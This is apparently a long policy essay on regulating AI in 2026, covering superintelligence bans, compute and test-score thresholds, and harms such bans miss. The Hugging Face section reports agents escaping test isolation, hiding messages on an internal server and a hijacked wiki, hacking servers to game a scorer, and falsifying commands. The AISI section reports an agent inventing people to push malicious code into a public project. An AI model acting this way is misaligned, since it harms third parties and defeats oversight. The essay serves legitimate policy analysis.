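The scheme also would not cover most of the criminal market. A program that writes exploits on request and waits for the next instruction isn't autonomous, so it counts as a tool. Aguirre accepts that tools could help people make chemical weapons or run scams, and he would also strictly limit which powerful models anyone may release to the public. A country that adopted his system ban would still need a law against criminal products.

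Autonomy is the weakest of the three boundaries. Developers put generality and intelligence into a model through expensive training, but somebody else can add a good deal of autonomy afterwards with a program that passes the model's answers to a computer and feeds the results back. The attack frameworks that spread in autumn 2026 do this. Such a program doesn't supply all of a system's autonomy, because developers also train models specifically for long independent tasks. Still, a fairly small piece of software could defeat a ban that allows general and highly intelligent systems as long as they only answer questions. Acemoglu's domain-confined models would give up generality instead, which is harder for a user to put back.

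### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supports removing autonomy from AI systems. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates the probability of each. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug damages the liver. If a theory with a probability of 70% implies a 10% risk, and its only rival, with a probability of 30%, implies a 60% risk, the answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 25%. Scientist AI is supposed to report how uncertain the answer is given the evidence, unlike a chatbot that has learned to sound confident because users approve of confidence.

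Bengio and his colleagues want researchers to use Scientist AI for science, including AI safety research. They also want to use it as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

The proposal is useful to legislators because people who are told not to build superintelligence will reasonably ask what they may build, and Scientist AI is one answer. But the boundary between permitted and banned systems is still hard to draw, because someone can turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Customers pay for agents, so companies will probably not switch to a system that only answers questions unless a government requires or pays them to.

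### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23, 2026. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law, but it is still the best available example of a system ban in legal language.

The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill was introduced. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A frontier model of 2026 arguably qualifies under that definition. By September 23, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system had to beat human performance in most domains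 or tasks. This is narrower, but Aguirre's objection still applies, because a model may beat the average adult at most written tasks and lose to a specialist at many of them. A second part of the definition covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

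The bill's most far-reaching provision bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Using such a system only inside a company counts as deployment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining these characteristics as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, and says it lists six. The table applies five of them, as Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe them, to a frontier coding agent and a narrow scientific model that only designs virus genomes.

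| Precursor trait | Frontier coding agent | Model that designs virus genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Yes, on the sponsors' own account | No |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes | No |
| Can "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably, if the test ignores safeguards | Quite possibly |
| Can deceive humans | Yes | No, because it produces only genetic sequences |
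| Can modify its own functions | Arguably, since it can edit the software that runs it | No |

The coding agent clearly fails. On the first trait, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, roughly twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. In November the company said it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded that it already had. A court might argue about what "greatly" means, but as Reason points out, the word "automate" doesn't depend on it.

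The virus model is a stranger case because it can't hold a conversation and nobody expects it to develop into superintelligence. If a court treats the list as conclusive, the model is illegal because it could help someone design a biological weapon. If the court also asks whether the trait "could lead to" superintelligence in this system, the model is probably legal, and the weapons trait doesn't cover the narrow systems that may be most useful for making weapons. A legislator worried about biological weapons would do better to regulate such models separately. The sponsors mentioned in their announcement that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, so they may want to cover these models. But Casar has said he is excited about medical breakthroughs, and some of those will probably come from very similar models.

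Scientist AI might also be illegal under the bill. Its designers want it to speed up research, including research on AI, and a system that understood biology well enough to be useful would also know things that help people make weapons. The bill could therefore ban one of the main alternatives to the AI its sponsors fear.

### The objection that it criminalises existing products

Reason mainly objects that the bill bans current systems for what future ones might do. It cites a September press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading companies' products are already illegal under the bill. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the bill prohibits possession, someone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model for security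 work might be breaking the law.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The pause does apply only above a certain amount of computing power, but the rule on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, has no such threshold, so his reply only partly answers the objection. The sponsors' summary also says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden trait. But no developer has shown how to remove a model's ability to hack without ruining its ability to program.

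Sanders and Casar might accept that current frontier models would have to be banned. They argue that the companies have already lost control of such systems, and from that point of view a ban that spared every existing product would be pointless. That position is coherent, but it is a much bigger demand than "ban superintelligence" suggests.

In November, Casar also called for a smaller law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

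### Banning an outcome or a measurement

Drafters can define a banned system by what it might do to the world or by something an inspector can measure. Campaigners often prefer the first kind of definition, such as AI that "could cause extinction". The part of the Sanders-Casar definition about destroying or disempowering humanity is also of this kind.

A ban defined by outcome, such as one on any system that "could cause extinction", covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so new technology doesn't make it obsolete. But nobody can safely test whether a system could end humanity. At trial, experts who think the model could do it would face experts who find the idea absurd. A company's lawyer would have the same problem before a training run, when even the developers don't know exactly what the model will be able to do. Depending on the judge, the definition might cover every frontier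 model or none, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids.

Punishing recklessness makes this worse. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The heads of several leading companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, so a prosecutor could use their warnings to show that they knew of the risk. An executive who had always dismissed the danger would be easier to defend. Such a law would be badly drafted because it would give companies a reason to keep quiet about danger.

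Measurable proxies avoid the vagueness. The most common is the computing power used in training, for which a standard rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of text. The largest models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

This is about 1/440 of the bill's limit of 10^25. A company can do the calculation before it starts training, and an inspector can check it against the company's records, which makes it possible to monitor training runs.

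But the amount of computation used in training becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability each year. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After five years, a developer needs only 1/32 as much, so a model trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations matches one that used 10^25 when the law passed. A fixed limit then misses the systems it was meant to stop. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a small model work on each problem for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run models addresses the longer working time. Lowering the training limit regularly would also help, but each reduction would cover more universities and small companies.

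Test scores are closer to what legislators care about, but limits based on them become obsolete even faster. A law passed in April 2026 could have prohibited any model that scored over 80% on CyberGym. That would have covered Claude Mythos Preview but not the weaker Opus 4.7. But one of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models has also scored slightly above 80%, so the law would have banned a commercial product that many people used for unrelated work. Scores also depend on the software around a model and on how long the model is given to work. If a high score made a product illegal, its developer would have a strong incentive to produce a low one.

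The US federal ban on assault weapons from 1994 to 2004 named particular models, listed features such as bayonet mounts, and limited new magazines to ten rounds. Because the ban made clear what was illegal, manufacturers removed the listed features and kept selling very similar rifles. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better, partly because a bomb needs a kind of uranium or plutonium that is hard to make in secret. Similarly, computing power is a good proxy for dangerous AI only while dangerous AI needs a lot of it.

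A sensible law would probably combine a definition of the outcome it aims to prevent with measurable limits, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad definition with lists for inspectors. The statute could define the outcome and order a regulator to keep the limits up to date. Prison sentences should depend on the limits, because people can check whether they are complying with them. The regulator could use the outcome definition to stop a project that stayed within every limit but still looked dangerous, without treating the people behind it as criminals.

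Narayanan considers a closed loop, in which AI builds better AI without meaningful human involvement, "much more important and tractable" to regulate than computing power, superintelligence or thresholds of harm. An inspector could ask who chose the experiments, who read the results and who approved the next training run. A company could evade such a rule by keeping an employee who approves everything, so the law would have to specify how much that person must understand. That is hard to define, though probably easier than superintelligence.

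### An alternative to slowing AI, or a slowdown by another name

Cappelletti's report says the Sanders-Casar bill "aims to dramatically slow down AI development", and Sanders used nearly the same words in an interview. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would postpone superintelligence until there are adequate protections, potentially for decades. Even Aguirre describes the choice not to replace humans as one that should hold "at least for a while". It is reasonable to call a ban a delay if it forbids what companies plan to build next and ends when that technology is safe.

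The other answer is that a system ban changes what companies work on. Under Aguirre's scheme, a company that reached the cap would put its money into smaller and more specialised systems, which might then improve faster than they do now. A pause would delay the same frontier models, while a lasting ban could lead the industry to make different products. People also judge pauses and lasting bans separately. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and the United States would be acting alone.

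How soon a cap on computing power slows AI progress depends on where the law sets it. Suppose that companies quadruple the computing power of their largest training runs every year, and a law caps it at 100 times the present level. The cap changes little for log 100 ÷ log 4 ≈ 3.3 years, although investors who see it coming may become more cautious. After that, computing power per training run can't grow, and progress depends on better methods. If the law instead sets the cap at the present level, the slowdown begins immediately.

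The precursor list in the Sanders-Casar bill sets a threshold that AI products already on sale exceed. It would restrict general-purpose models more than any of Amodei's pacing proposals, all of which let training continue. It would barely affect a narrow model with none of the listed traits, such as one that forecasts the weather.

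## Harms that a ban on criminal uses does not reach

A ban on AI tools for cybercriminals can prevent only harm that criminals initiate. Several of the most serious security problems of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, did not start with a criminal.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Two reports from August 26 explain the incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information. They also left much of the reading to AI agents, which they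 found unreliable.

OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw. To pass, an agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. But the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the specified way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up.

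Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and to reach the internet through it. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face passwords left exposed online. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack that followed, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Then they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's security staff noticed on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

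Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program. Early reports had assumed they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing the test, and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

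Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, and a few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the time joined in.

The tool offence drafted earlier would not have covered any of this, because OpenAI had not made its models primarily for crime. It had built the main one for research and never released it, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was an ordinary commercial product. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability to find out which safeguards they needed, as most legislators would want. A ban on using AI to break into computers would not have applied either, because no one at OpenAI used an agent for that purpose.

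### The British test and the German wiki

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month, but its agents did not have to escape. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do for a capable attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

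In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. Mistakes in some instructions had led agents to conclude they couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

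It is even less clear whom a prosecutor would charge here. Anthropic had trained the model, and a government body was running it with the filters off, by agreement, to protect the public.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. They imitated an administrator's name by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it describes software as if it were a person and draws attention away from the people who set the task and decided how closely to watch the agents.

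### Hacking without a guilty mind

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) argues in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that this is the main obstacle to charging an AI company, since nobody at OpenAI or its competitors told an agent to commit a crime.

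Lawyers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, "would not be looking at" a charge under the present law. Bailey also doubts that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used.

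Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks a company could claim ignorance only the first time. After several incidents, every developer knows what its agents can do, so another attack would be "at a minimum knowing".

Kajunju's argument depends on a broad definition of knowledge. A developer now knows that an agent might break into something, but that is different from knowing, during a test, that an agent is inside a particular company's server. Bailey's reading seems closer to the statute, though specific warnings would strengthen a prosecutor's case. One OpenAI team had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand their significance. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the company knew what one of its teams knew, and that this counted as knowing about a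 break-in that had not yet happened.

The problem extends beyond computer crime. In 2015 Volkswagen was caught selling cars whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could ask what they had intended. Schneier points out that an AI asked to improve an engine's performance and pass the tests might find the same trick by itself. The programmers would see good results and might never learn why. The cars would pollute just as much even though nobody had decided to cheat.

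### Other ways to hold a developer responsible

A victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone meant harm. The victim must generally show that the company had a duty to take care, that it took too little, and that this caused a loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the middle question as a formula, under which a precaution is worth taking if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

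Suppose an escaped agent would cause $20 million of damage, and $500,000 of continuous monitoring would cut the chance of an escape during a year of testing from 10% to 2%. Monitoring would then prevent 0.08 × $20 million = $1.6 million of damage on average, so a company that wouldn't pay for it has been careless.

OpenAI's report would help a plaintiff make this argument. The company already used software to read the reasoning that many of its models write before they act, but it did not run it on the tests in July. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. A defence lawyer would reply that OpenAI has since improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have missed more.

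Negligence law has other limits. American courts often refuse compensation for financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A victim also has to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 but learned of OpenAI's part in it only when OpenAI came forward several days later. A smaller company attacked by a less forthcoming developer might never know whom to sue.

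Johnson's article also raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could treat such attacks as an unfair or deceptive practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That test fits an agent leaking thousands of customers' medical records much better than it fits an agent attacking another technology company. A deception case would need a misleading statement, such as a promise that the agents could not reach the internet. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. But it can order years of outside audits, and fine the company if it breaks the order.

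Others Johnson interviewed suggested new laws or action by state regulators. A new law could avoid the argument about intent by punishing companies for specific failures, such as not isolating or monitoring an agent with strong hacking skills, or not reporting its escape. Prosecutors would then have to prove only what the company did or failed to do. This would also address Bailey's concern, since the hacking statute could stay neutral while a separate safety law dealt with agents.

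Such a law would need a process for learning from incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log cases in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users, and have the most serious ones investigated further. But cases like the German wiki can stay secret for months if only the company sees the log.

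### How fixing PHP helped attackers

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, had to reveal two serious flaws in order to repair them. The people who found the flaws were trying to protect those websites.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing a different problem. At the time, nobody could show that an attacker could use it. The security team couldn't agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a "structural failure".

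AI changed this in the summer of 2026. On August 11, the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol in a programme that helps open-source software maintainers.

The maintainers then had to publish a fix without helping attackers more than necessary. Anyone can find where a program was weak by comparing the old version with the repaired one. A skilled person might once have needed days for this, but Reuters, quoted by Krugman, reported that AI tools could now do it "with little effort". The maintainers therefore gave the fix to large hosting companies in confidence, to protect as many sites as possible before the public release on October 21.

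The secret got out slightly early. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration. The foundation also accused another company, Chainguard, of releasing software containing the fix before the agreed time. The maintainers moved their own announcement forward by a day, while companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline.

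The patches weren't the attackers' only source of information. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the patches were released, though mass activity began shortly after the release. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) thinks a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them on their own.

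The disaster that many experts expected had not happened by the end of October. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed attackers were using the flaws, but that there was no sign yet of mass exploitation. Whittaker attributes this partly to the weeks of secrecy and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The danger will last for years, since Cisco researchers estimate that about half the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which was left over from an incomplete earlier repair.

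A ban on criminal AI tools could have helped a little by letting police charge someone who sold an AI product for attacking unpatched PHP sites, and by hindering intruders who couldn't build such a product themselves. But it would not have affected Calif, OpenAI or the patch. It also would not have stopped skilled attackers from asking a general coding model to compare two versions of a program, a comparison programmers routinely make.

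A broader ban on using AI to look for flaws would probably have made matters worse. If the October 17 attackers found the flaws independently, they would have been the only ones who knew about them for longer. If they stole the details, the ban would have prevented those attacks but left the flaws in place for the next person with a capable model to find. The maintainers had 67 days between the August reports and the first known attempts.

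More money for maintainers would have addressed the delay more directly. Since July the PHP security team has published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort these reports, but a person still makes every decision, and Whittaker describes the foundation as badly short of funds.

### Governments that hack

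Some of the people who exploited the PHP flaws may have been working for a government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that used an AI-assisted attack to take full control of 25 servers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers possible North Korean activity and a break-in at a European government body, where investigators saw signs of agentic AI. These attributions could be wrong, since it is often hard to establish who carried out an attack.

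If the attackers work for a government, a criminal ban would have little effect on them. A government is unlikely to arrest its own hackers or hand them over to the country they attacked. It can also build its own tools or hire a contractor, so it doesn't depend on sellers that other countries' police might shut down.

Governments also exempt themselves from the bans they pass. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not prohibit lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American ban on bugging devices also has an exemption for government. A legislature that banned AI hacking tools would almost certainly do the same, because its agencies use such tools to investigate criminals and spy on other countries.

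These exemptions create a risk for everyone else, because a tool made for a lawful user can leak. In 2017 someone published an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. Within weeks it was part of WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals and that the United States and Britain later blamed on North Korea. Lawmakers can't realistically remove the exemptions, but they could limit them to named agencies and licensed contractors, require those users to protect their tools as carefully as weapons, and require someone outside the agency to review any decision to keep a flaw secret.

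### Rules for testing and containment

People who want to regulate AI's direction can reply that these cases call for better rules, not slower progress. A law could require developers to isolate agents during tests, monitor them, give them a safe way to abandon an impossible task, and prove that safeguards work before release. Such rules would govern how companies build and handle AI without limiting how quickly they develop the next model.

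The Hugging Face incident supports much of this reply. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could reduce its models' tendency to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. The models had the same hacking ability in both settings. AISI is also adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, which do not require anyone to delay a new model. These measures have a drawback, because testers remove protections to find out what a model can do without them. But a tester can let the model attack a simulated network while preventing it from reaching a real one.

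In practice, containment slowed OpenAI down. The company paused some training of its latest models to improve security, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI described "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". These delays came from catching up after a failure, and a company that had prepared properly might have lost much less time. Even so, a rule can greatly affect the pace of AI without being meant to.

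Containment may also become harder as models improve. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and a future model may find more. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones they caught were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Monitoring is much less useful if the agent can tamper with the record that the monitor reads.

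The reply therefore refutes the claim that only a slowdown could have prevented July's break-in. It gives much less support to application bans, because a duty to contain an agent applies to every developer, even when the application is lawful. Such a duty also wouldn't stop a foreign government that ignores the rules, and it would do little to protect an unpatched web server. A containment law must also specify what happens when a developer can't show that it can contain its newest model. If the developer must not run the model until it can, the law will limit the pace of AI development whenever models improve faster than the means of containing them.

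## Comparing application bans with slowing development

A containment law slows AI development only when a developer falls behind on security. Most people who want a slowdown would rather set the pace in advance, but they disagree about what to limit.

### Ways to slow AI down

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts proposals for slowing AI development into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Input limits restrict the resources, mainly computing power, that companies put into AI development. Safety gates require companies to meet a standard before continuing. Speed limits cap progress over a given period. Leicht would combine all three but doesn't want people to confuse them with safety regulation. Someone who opposes every safety rule could still want slower progress, because it gives defenders and legislators time to react and makes a later crackdown less likely.

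Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, is a speed limit. The November plan also has a safety gate, which would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a set procedure so that they couldn't decide arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over the decisions, because nobody can yet assess such risks well.

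Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, puts more faith in input limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four measures that the US government could take without waiting for other countries:

- a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
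- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company

The minimum shares would leave a company 5% of its computing power for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project really was safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used its safety research share to improve its models would be helping its competitors.

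Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk the best measure in principle but the hardest to carry out. Their example is a limit of 1% a month on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A company that used its full allowance every month would still create a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12).

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international deal that would go further. Countries would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power and move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. They would also track new chips and restrict research that makes the limit easier to get around. People could keep using existing models.

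These rules would be hard to draft for some of the same reasons as an application ban. "Significantly greater capabilities", the trigger for Amodei's wait, is about as vague as "primarily for crime". Leicht thinks companies could game input limits fairly easily. For example, a company might count an experiment as customer service by having a friendly customer order it. But the rules should be easier to enforce. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their offices, auditors and enormous data centres make them easier to trace than people who sell criminal chatbots under a username and take payment at a cryptocurrency address.

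### How much time a wait would buy

In September, Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before AI reached its most dangerous capabilities, but the waiting period would probably provide much less time.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.

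*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found a similar result for superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so the two estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

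In these results, each day of waiting produces about 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days, but only 2.1 when it is 60. At the lower rate, a year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months, and the falling rate suggests it would take longer. The nine-month rule that Lifland and colleagues propose is therefore much closer than Amodei's own proposal to what he wanted in September.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow down to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85. He thinks the driver should stop.

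### Slowdowns that have already happened

There were a few small slowdowns in 2026, though nobody designed them as experiments.

The US government's temporary restrictions on finished models from Anthropic and OpenAI limited who could use them but didn't stop either company from training new ones. The restrictions therefore probably did more to slow the spread of hacking ability than to slow the development of more advanced models. They also show that a government can quickly restrict a named company's product without proving that anyone has committed a crime.

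OpenAI's pauses in training after the Hugging Face break-in affected development itself and gave engineers time to repair a failure they already understood. The engineers might not have used the same weeks as well if they had been looking for dangers nobody had yet found.

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run was milder because other research continued, so the AI Futures Project expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the company announced the delay and the 14-day wait. Investors evidently didn't expect either to cost the company much, which fits the forecasts that neither would change much.

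Each of these slowdowns affected only one or two companies, and rivals remained free to catch up. A company can clearly survive a short pause, but nobody has measured whether any of these pauses prevented harm. Nobody has tried an industry-wide slowdown.

### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu would rather debate AI's direction, but he and fellow economist Todd Lensman have developed an economic argument for slowing down that doesn't depend on superintelligence. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

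Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but people learn by waiting. In the paper's main example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty.

A sector should switch to the new technology when

this year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck

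At first the new technology is hardly better than the old one, so a sector loses little by waiting. The gain from switching grows as the technology improves, while the chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one. Eventually the gain is large enough to justify the risk, and the sector should switch. This point comes later the more damage a disaster would do in that sector. The best policy for the whole economy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the safest sectors.

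At the paper's lower growth rate for the new technology, the formula puts adoption at about 3% of sectors after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. Adoption is very slow at first, then speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. When they raise the new technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of about 40. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses less of their total value. The result holds only if the possible damage is larger than the technology's output. If the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

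Companies in this model adopt the new technology too early because they ignore damage to other people. One remedy is a tax on using the technology, which would slow every sector down, but a tax at a single rate can't change the order in which sectors adopt.

Suppose a disaster at a social media platform would make the platform lose 1 and society as a whole lose 10, while a disaster at a parcel company would make the company lose 2 and nobody else lose anything. The platform has less to lose, so it adopts AI first. A tax delays both companies, but the platform still adopts first whatever the rate, even though it would be much better for society if it adopted last. A tax high enough to stop the platform from adopting AI also stops the parcel company, which puts nobody else at risk.

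Acemoglu and Lensman propose barring the most harmful sectors from using the technology for a time and letting the others choose whether to use it. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone, and they find that combining it with a general tax works even better. A general tax is enough by itself only when the companies with the most to lose are also those that could do society the most harm.

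This is a good argument for regulating both pace and direction, but it applies only partly to criminal tools. The model covers how fast businesses adopt a technology. It takes the speed of invention as given and assumes that sectors obey the regulator. A regulator can keep AI out of schools for five years, but criminals don't wait for permission, and they can use the same AI model as the parcel company.

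Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They admit that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying the technology in a few places. Gans argues in a working paper that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many situations than restricting them in advance. This is unlikely to hold when the seller is anonymous.

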